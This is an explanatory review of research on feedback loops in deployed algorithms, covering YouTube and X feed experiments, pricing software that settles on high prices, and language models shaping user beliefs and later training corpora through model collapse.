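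At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied habits, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, purchases across the whole audience became more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. With one recommender, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchase histories more than doubled. On Last.fm, where listeners had far more artists to choose from, the changes across the audience were mild.

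Over the months, however, each person's choices became steadily less varied at every adoption rate. The same team had earlier reported that the loop increases individual diversity (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*). In their newer paper, they attribute such findings to comparing people only at the end of a simulation.

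Recommendations may not have caused this individual narrowing. It also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation, so there it must have had another cause. When simulated people chose alone, 40 per cent of their options came from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from overall bestsellers, which creates a feedback loop without any recommender. The measure of narrowing can also rise when someone's choices become more varied, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculated each person's Gini coefficient only across the items in that person's history. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and tea ten times has a coefficient of 0, which rises to 0.29 if they then try cocoa once.

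The concentration of the whole audience is better evidence that recommendations had an effect, because on Amazon it grew with the adoption rate. Over time it rose quickly and then levelled off, so the simulated market seemed to be approaching a steady state. But Barlacchi and colleagues kept each adoption rate fixed throughout and never turned a recommender off, so their results can't show whether the bestsellers would have lost their lead without one.

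### How quickly YouTube's recommendations change

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues measured how long YouTube keeps recommending partisan videos to someone who has stopped watching them (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). They used bots, programs that log in and play videos automatically. Each bot first watched 30 videos from the history of a real American who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched moderate news.

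The sidebar, which lists suggestions beside the video that is playing, looked the same as a moderate viewer's after about 30 videos from the moderate history. That is about two hours of viewing at the bots' average of just under four minutes a video. Other bots watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history before switching, and their sidebars lost the partisan slant at the same rate.

The homepage took longer. Its average slant also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. For bots with the longer history, the slant was still declining when the test ended. This gradual fading is persistence, not hysteresis, although the test was too short to show whether the last far-right videos would eventually have disappeared.

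The bots had no opinions and changed their viewing because the researchers programmed them to, so the experiment shows how long YouTube's recommender keeps acting on a viewer's history, but not how long the viewer is affected. A second experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggests that the viewer matters more than the recommender. Some bots replayed the first half of a real person's viewing history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. They ended up with less partisan videos than the person had gone on to watch, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Those viewers' preferences, however they had formed, kept their viewing more partisan than the recommendations alone would have.

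The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube's recommender gives a view less weight as days pass, and not just as newer views accumulate, recommendations to ordinary users might change at a different rate. The results apply only to YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said the change had greatly reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation.

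### Turning X's feed on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. They first asked people which feed they normally used, and 76 per cent named the algorithmic one. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 per cent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

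This design amounts to two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed, among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. The second made the same comparison for the opposite switch, among 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. For the four attitude measures, a positive number means a more conservative position.

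| Measure | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.140 (P = 0.014) | −0.055 (P = 0.081) |
| Policy priorities | +0.111 (P = 0.016) | +0.035 (P = 0.150) |
| Views on the investigations into Donald Trump | +0.083 (P = 0.026) | 0.000 (P = 0.992) |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 (P = 0.007) | +0.007 (P = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 (P = 0.004) | +0.017 (P = 0.453) |
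| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 (P = 0.824) | +0.002 (P = 0.883) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2 per cent of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views barely changed.

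The algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect on attitudes, and the small estimate is in the same conservative direction as the effect of turning it on. The study had enough participants to rule out a full reversal of −0.12, because the combined estimate of +0.017 and its P value imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If turning the algorithm off exactly undid turning it on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

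### The accounts that people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6 per cent of the chronological ones. Posts by political activists made up 27.3 per cent and 21.5 per cent respectively, and posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent and 26.7 per cent.

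People who see a new account in their feed can decide to follow it. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The clearest increase was in follows of conservative political activists (0.18 standard deviations, P = 0.010). The switch had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets. These figures come from the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

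When people turned the algorithm off, they did not noticeably change which accounts they followed. The chronological feed consists of posts from those accounts, so someone who followed ten activists at the algorithm's suggestion will still see their posts after switching it off.

The extension also let the researchers check what people would see if they switched back to the chronological feed. After participants had used the algorithm for about seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points (28 per cent) higher. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

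This is the study's best evidence of hysteresis. The user can return the setting to its old value with one tap, but restoring the old feed also requires unfollowing the new accounts. However, this evidence concerns what people would see, not what they believe.

### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The result for attitudes is harder to interpret because different people took part in the two experiments. Those who started on the chronological feed had rejected the default. On average they were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more often and more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. If people who accept a default feed also react less to what is in it, turning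 the algorithm off would not have changed their views even if it had no lasting effect on them.

Slow fading could also produce the same result, because seven weeks is too short to distinguish an effect that fades over a year from one that never fades. Suppose the algorithm had once moved its regular users' attitudes by 0.124 standard deviations, and that half of what remains of this shift disappears every six months once the algorithm is switched off. After seven weeks, 83 per cent of the shift would remain. Attitudes would have moved back by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is consistent with the data. A half-life much shorter than four months would probably have produced a detectable change, but a longer one would not.

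It is also possible that attitudes would fade quickly if people stopped seeing the posts behind them. Among the 599 people who used the extension at the end of the study, turning the algorithm off did not significantly change the share of conservative posts in their feeds. Their views may have stayed the same because they were still seeing similar arguments. In that case, the algorithm's lasting effect is on which accounts people follow, and their attitudes persist only while they keep seeing similar posts from those accounts.

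No participant in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off, so Gauthier and colleagues did not observe whether the effects last after it is removed. Some accounts go further than this evidence, including Nature Asia's, which says that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), independent researchers praised the experiment's design, and one of them, Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that nobody knows whether the effect would strengthen or fade in the longer term. A trial that turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and followed them for many months, would help to show whether the effect lasts.

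### Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested only the effect of switching a recommender off. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

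The X experiment shows that a feed algorithm can have political influence even if switching it off has no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on changed attitudes but turning it off did not, so they would have missed its influence if they had only tested turning it off. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the team, said that people in the earlier studies may already have used the algorithm for years.

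Still, lasting follow lists can't explain all of the results from Meta's platforms. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes a related experiment that reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This changed what people saw from their existing connections, but their attitudes did not change. Perhaps Facebook's algorithm never had much effect on attitudes, or perhaps its effect no longer depended on the feed. To tell which, researchers would need to turn the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and such people are hard to find on a platform where nearly everyone has had it for years.

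The platforms may also differ. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. Walter Quattrociocchi, who also spoke to Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever political posts drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative ones. If so, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion in another direction elsewhere.

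### What it takes to clear the effects

If follow lists preserve a recommender's influence, changing the lists should have an effect that changing the ranking does not. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports an experiment that tested something close to this. Researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers, and the users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 per cent compared with a control group. The improvement lasted at least six months. An unfollowed account stays off the list unless the user adds it again, so a follow list may preserve a correction as well as it preserves the original partisan slant. The experiment did not establish that an algorithm had led people to those influencers.

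Removing posts can also have an effect without changing the list. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. These feelings can therefore move in both directions within days, so the lack of change in the on-off experiment does not mean they are fixed. In *The Elite Effect* (2026), Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues likewise found that hiding political leaders' posts on X made people less susceptible to misinformation.

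Leaving a platform removes both the ranking and the follow list. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018 and became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Closing a platform does not necessarily change what its users look for. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall because they found it elsewhere.

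The recommender's profile of a user therefore changes fastest, at least on YouTube, because new viewing soon outweighs the old. Homepage recommendations take longer to change than sidebar ones, but both change without the user deleting their history. By contrast, an account that someone followed under the algorithm stays on their follow list until they remove it, and X users did not noticeably change their lists during seven weeks without the algorithm. The effect on attitudes is the least certain, because the experiments can't yet separate views that last on their own from views that familiar accounts keep reinforcing. If a platform removes its ranking model but leaves follow lists alone, the old model will still partly influence what people see.

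## Do pricing algorithms stay at high prices once they reach them?

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords increasingly use software that sets prices using data on past sales and rivals' prices. The prices it sets affect the sales it later learns from, so this too is a deployment feedback loop. Regulators worry that competing programs could settle on supracompetitive prices (higher than competition between the same firms would produce) without anyone agreeing to it. In simulations, such prices can be very hard to bring down. There is field evidence that prices rise when competing firms adopt pricing software, but much less evidence on what happens when they stop using it.

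### How a firm can miss a profitable price cut

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 if both choose the high price and 6 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more that day by choosing the low price, so firms that cared only about that day's earnings would both choose it.

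Each firm's program keeps a table of estimated values, with an entry for each price in each situation. A situation here means the two prices that the firms charged the day before. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price. After each day the program updates only the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (today's profit + δ × best entry in tomorrow's situation).

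The learning rate, α, sets how far one day's result moves the entry, and the discount factor, δ, sets how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's. Here α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and every entry starts at 0. At first the program experiments by choosing prices at random, with higher-entry prices more likely to be chosen. After a fixed date it always chooses the price with the highest entry.

Suppose that, by chance, both firms charge the high price on every day of the experiment. In the situation where both prices were high the day before, the entry for the high price rises from 0 to 1, then 1.99, then 2.97. It is moving toward 100, the value of earning 10 a day forever at this discount factor. The entry for the low price stays at 0 because neither firm has tried it in that situation. When the experiment ends, both programs keep choosing the high price, so neither ever learns what undercutting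 would earn. The lender that rejected all self-employed applicants had the same problem.

The program would need many trials of the low price to correct its entry. If one firm cut its price for a day and the rival did not react, the firm would earn 14 instead of 10 that day, so the cut would be worth 104. But each trial moves the entry only a tenth of the way toward the value observed. Starting from 0, the entry for the low price would take 31 trials to pass 100, even if the table already held the right value for the day after the cut. After fewer trials, the program would go straight back to the high price.

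### When a price becomes permanent

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) gives two conditions for this to happen with any number of firms and prices. Both apply to the tables at the moment experimentation ends. First, the high price must have the highest entry, both in the firms' current situation and in the situation where every firm charged the high price the day before. Second, in the latter situation, no other price may have an entry above the value of charging the high price forever, which is 100 in the example.

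The limit of 100 matters because entries can start too high. If the high price had an entry of 130 and the low price one of 120, the firm would choose the high price at first. The high price's entry would then sink towards 100, and the firm would switch once it fell below 120. If both conditions hold for every firm, all of them charge the high price from then on, which is called an absorbing state. Both conditions concern only what the tables contain, so they can hold even if undercutting would be profitable in reality. The result also holds if experimentation fades quickly enough instead of stopping on a fixed date.

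Chica and colleagues also calculated a minimum probability that firms starting with empty tables get locked in. It counts only the path on which every firm charges the high price throughout the experiment. In the example, the relevant entries are all 0 for the first two days, so each firm is equally likely to choose either price, and the chance that both choose the high price on both days is 1 in 16. After that, the growing entry makes the high price increasingly likely. If a price's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its entry, the whole path has a probability of about 2.2 per cent, even if the experiment goes on for years. The true probability of lock-in could be much higher, because other paths can also lead to it. The minimum rises if firms experiment less or learn faster.

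The same argument applies to any price at which every firm makes a profit, including the competitive one. In the example, the minimum probability of locking in at the low price is about 0.7 per cent. Chica and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which outcome is more likely by comparing the two minimums. But the same firms with the same software can end up at either price, depending on luck during the experiment. The outcome is path dependent, so a high price does not prove that something about the market made it inevitable.

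Switching off one of the two programs may leave the other stuck at the high price. Suppose a manager at one firm switches the program off and charges the low price every day. The other program is soon in a situation that is new to it, with its own price high and its rival's low. Its entries for both prices are 0 there, so it picks at random. If it picks the high price, it earns 2, which raises that entry above 0, and it then picks the high price every day, although the low price would earn 6. The chance of this is one half, and it lasts until someone restarts the program's experiments.

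### High prices that recover from a cut

The current debate largely began with simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in 1,000 simulated markets until their choices stabilised. Each program chose among 15 prices using a table of 3,375 entries. On average, the programs' profits ended up 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

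Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival retaliated by cutting its own price, unlike the rival in the two-price example, which has no learned response to a cut. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back to their old level, mostly within five to seven periods. The retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. In 92 per cent of the simulated markets, prices returned to the same long-run level from every possible pair of starting prices.

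These prices would therefore return after a brief cut, whether it came from a sales promotion or a regulator's order. But the test kept the learned strategies fixed, so it can't show whether the high prices would survive a new round of learning. Where both programs settled on the same price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across markets, although the programs and the simulated customers were identical each time. With the learned strategies fixed, a typical market had only one resting price, which depended on the programs' earlier experiments.

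### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists disagree about how often retaliation sustains high prices in simulations, as Chica and colleagues describe. In a 2023 paper, Calvano's team called collusion "genuine" if the programs reward high prices and punish cuts, and "spurious" if they have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion to poor exploration. The lock-in that Chica and colleagues derived from empty tables is spurious by the Calvano team's definition.

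The original simulations contain some evidence that retaliation matters. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate against a price cut, made only modest gains over competitive profits. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits and so had little to lose from retaliation. When the discount factor, which sets that weight, fell to 0.35, the gain dropped from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. This second test is more convincing, because removing a program's memory also shrinks its table to 15 entries, which it can explore far more thoroughly. It is still imperfect, because the discount factor also affects how fast a program learns, as Calvano and colleagues note.

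More experimentation should reverse spurious collusion. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore what rivals charge. If these sellers vary their prices too little, prices can settle anywhere within a range. In three simulations with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the collusive level in another and in between in the third. If the sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level, though the experiments reduce their revenue.

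A better-informed rival can also bring high prices down. Wu and Zeevi proved that sellers who include rivals' prices in their demand models earn more than those who don't, and that the market reaches the competitive price when such sellers are present. Firms whose prices are high because their models omit rivals' prices therefore have a reason to add them, which lowers prices. But the sellers in this analysis consider only the next period's revenue, so they could not have learned to punish rivals for cutting prices.

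*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) points out that earlier simulations gave every firm the same learning settings. When the settings differed, it was hard for all the firms to earn profits above the competitive level at the same time. A somewhat more complex program, which also learned to model its rivals' behaviour, restored those profits. Using software from different vendors may therefore protect customers from high prices when the programs are simple, but not when they are more sophisticated.

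A regulator could look for genuine collusion by forcing a price cut and watching for retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues did. Chica and colleagues point out that this test can miss spurious collusion, which may involve no retaliation. An auditor with access to a firm's table could instead check Chica and colleagues' two conditions directly.

### How long the learning takes

The programs in the original simulations needed about a million periods to settle, or 114 years if each period is one hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tried a newer method, soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks. Each result also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program experiments most where its estimates are least certain. Some pairs of programs reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years at the same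 rate.

The gain in speed reduced reliability. Learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 per cent of Frick's tests. In most other cases where prices were high, a cut would have been profitable, but the gain was typically only a few hundredths of one per cent. Demand in Frick's simulated market did not vary randomly. In a real market, where it does, a firm would struggle to detect such a small gain, so prices might stay high even without any threat of retaliation.

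### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records for 2016 to 2018. Stations do not announce that they have bought pricing software, so the team looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. They identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which adopted in the spring and summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

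Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for example in how good their managers are. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted, reasoning that a head office's decision does not depend on conditions in one postcode. Adoption did not significantly change the average margin (the pump price minus wholesale cost and taxes) at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, if both did.

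That estimate is imprecise because both stations adopted in only about 100 postcodes. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66 per cent. The figure has also changed between versions. A 2020 draft by Assad put the increase at 28 per cent. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, reported almost 40 per cent for markets with two or three stations, after the team changed how it identified adopters. The version published in 2024, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, keeps the main result that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

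The increase took time to appear, as the 2021 version shows.

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Change in the chance of answering a rival's price cut with an immediate cut |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | +0.6 | +6 percentage points |
| Next six months | +1.2 | +8 percentage points |
| After a year | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

Only one of the three margin increases, the one after a year, is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but all three changes in the response to price cuts are significant. Stations did not become quicker to follow a rival's price increase.

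Assad and colleagues think the software gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. If the programs had been bad at competing, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later. The delay before margins rose doesn't prove this, because spurious lock-in also appears only once experimentation declines. The programs' growing tendency to match price cuts is better evidence that they were punishing undercutting.

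However, the timing doesn't fit the simulations well. Stations that began changing their prices more often went from six changes a day to nine, or about 3,300 a year. Even Frick's faster programs needed 50,000 periods. Clark and Ershov explain that software vendors train their programs on historical data before a station starts using them, which may account for some of the difference. The stations may also use quite different methods from those simulated, since the vendors reveal little about how their products work.

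Margins did not rise where only one of two stations had adopted the software, compared with postcodes where neither had. But the study did not follow any postcodes in which both stations adopted and one then stopped, so it does not show whether margins would come back down. If the market shows hysteresis, withdrawing the software from one station could fail to undo the rise. A manager who has watched customers pay an extra 3 cents a litre for a year might well keep charging it.

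### Rental software in the United States

The German study's data don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. In the American rental market, the dispute centres on a shared supplier, RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. By 2023 RealPage faced more than 20 lawsuits claiming that its software let landlords coordinate on higher rents, according to Clark and Ershov. The US Department of Justice also sued in 2024, alleging that the software pooled private data from competing landlords, according to Chica and colleagues.

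If coordination did happen in this way, the programs did not need to learn it by trial and error. American law generally allows high prices that firms reach without any agreement, so high prices set by two independent Q-learning programs would probably be legal. Sharing private data through a common supplier, however, can count as an agreement. Coordination through a supplier should also be easier to stop, because a court can order the supplier to cut off the data.

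In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using the software raised rents more than others when the market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. This supports an innocent explanation, that the software helps landlords follow the market and fill empty flats. But a model in which landlords coordinate fitted the rents better than one in which each pursues its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a flat. That estimate depends on their model of what competing landlords would have charged, which nobody can observe.

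RealPage denies that its software harmed competition. It says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations, that the software sometimes recommends lower rents, and that it reduces vacancies.

In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, but the company may still train its models on such data once the data are at least 12 months old. So during the first year, all the private data available for training predates the settlement. If coordination had inflated those rents, the new models could learn from the inflated figures, much as a new policing model can learn from the records of old patrols. Some governments have gone further. San Francisco banned landlords from using such software in 2024, and New York State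 passed its own restrictions in 2025.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can't show whether these measures lowered rents. San Francisco's rents rose in 2025, after its ban, but AI companies were hiring there and demand for housing was growing. In Austin, Texas, rents fell in 2023 and 2024 without a ban, after builders completed an unusually large number of flats. Changes like these could easily hide an effect of $25 a month.

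Timing also makes the effects of the bans hard to measure. Landlords had faced lawsuits since 2022, so some may have changed how they used the software well before any ban applied to them. Leases also delay the effect. If most tenants sign for a year and renewals are spread evenly, only about half of them will have a new rent six months after a ban, even if landlords change their prices at once. Researchers who looked at average rents too early could mistake this delay for entrenchment.

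Comparing buildings that used the software with neighbours that didn't would remove some local differences but could understate the effect. When some landlords raise rents together, their competitors can charge more too, so both groups' rents might fall after a ban. A more reliable study would compare rents on new leases before and after the data sharing stopped, in areas where many landlords had used the software and areas where few had, and would account for new construction in each area.

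## Do language models leave lasting marks on the people and text they learn from?

Like pricing programs that learn from prices they helped to set, language models increasingly learn from text they helped to write. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, called a corpus, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these predictions to compose answers. People paste some of these answers into emails, articles and web pages, and pick up some of the wording and ideas. Developers then collect new text and records of how users responded to the chatbot, and train the next model on both.

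When a company retires a model, the text the model generated stays in circulation, and the people who used it keep whatever they learned from it. Researchers know much more about the effects on text than about the effects on people.

### A belief that feeds on itself

Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement, with some random error, and combines all their measurements so far with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot then combines the users' estimates into a new one. Users treat the chatbot's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then collects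 these double-counted estimates, and everyone's confidence grows faster than the evidence does.

The result depends on two weights. The chatbot gives each user's estimate a weight of λ1, and each user gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the users converge on the truth if

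(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 ≤ 1,

and that they never do if the product is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to prevent it.

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2, so their product is 4. Confidence then doubles in a typical round, while each user gains only one new measurement. In the long run, the first two rounds of measurements make up three-quarters of the shared estimate. Chance errors in those early measurements therefore never average out, which makes the outcome path dependent.

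However, "false" here means only "not exactly right". The users' random errors largely cancel, so in this example the shared estimate would typically miss the truth by about 6 per cent of one user's usual measurement error. A serious mistake requires early evidence that misleads most users in the same direction. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot gives its whole user base no more weight than a single user, λ1 is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ2 above 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

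Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only while the weights stay high. Each simulated user keeps a separate tally of their own measurements, which becomes more accurate over time. If users stopped listening to the chatbot, their estimates would return to that tally in the next round. If they only trusted it less, so that the product fell from 4 to ¼, the excess confidence would halve in a typical round and take roughly as long to disappear as it had taken to build up. The threshold is the same in both directions, so this is not hysteresis. But real people probably don't keep such a tally, and someone who has forgotten why they once disagreed with a chatbot can't recover their earlier view this way.

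Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people with views on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's views and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and ended up near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The simulations show that such a loop can produce agreement, but they don't show that real users would behave this way.

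### Did new versions of ChatGPT narrow what people wrote about?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with OpenAI's models, gathered through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree, and ranges from 0 if the concepts are all identical to 1 if they are all unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

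If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. Qiu and colleagues found a statistically significant downward bend in the diversity trend at each of the three version changes they tested. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of the changes but gave mixed results for the third. Over the whole year, the value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

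Gradual changes in who uses a website, or in what they ask about, should produce a smooth trend, so looking for bends rules out those explanations. It can't rule out other changes that happened at about the same time, such as the start of an exam season, or a new version that attracts different requests because it is better at certain tasks. To allow for changes in the mix of users, Qiu and colleagues also followed fewer than 300 heavy users individually, accounting for the date, language and length of their conversations. All six estimates suggested less diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07). This makes it less likely that the bends came only from new people arriving, but the same people may have brought different tasks to the new version.

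Even proof that new versions narrow conversations would not establish a feedback loop, because a version might do this by refusing certain subjects, whether or not its developers had trained it on earlier users' text. To isolate the loop, a developer could train two versions that differ only in whether their data include recent users' text, and assign users to them at random. The conversations also show what people ask a chatbot about, which is not the same as what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. Because the site moved only to newer versions, the data can't show whether diversity would have recovered under an old one.

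### When models train on their own output

Language models also affect the text that later models learn from. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output, a process known as model collapse. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), they described the damage as "irreversible defects", in which rare events disappear from the models' output.

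Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words, and each new model learns only from a million words generated by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces every word's frequency perfectly, the word has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the next corpus. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. A word that appears ten times has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of vanishing in the first generation, although its frequency may drift towards zero later.

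Rare material starts to disappear in the first generation, but the loss of all variety takes far longer. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) uses a simple model of this kind to show that the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data in each generation. In that model, total collapse is therefore not a present threat for a corpus of trillions of words.

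Many early studies assumed that each model's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep the original data and add to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they replaced the stories with each model's output, prediction errors rose with every generation, and by the eighth a model was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the output to the stories instead, errors stayed level or fell.

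A simpler statistical model explains the difference. Suppose the first model has a squared error of 1. If each generation's output replaces the last, every generation adds another 1. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its random errors shift the model by only 1/i as much and add 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the original data but generating a larger corpus each time. The squared error is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

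| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all later output | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

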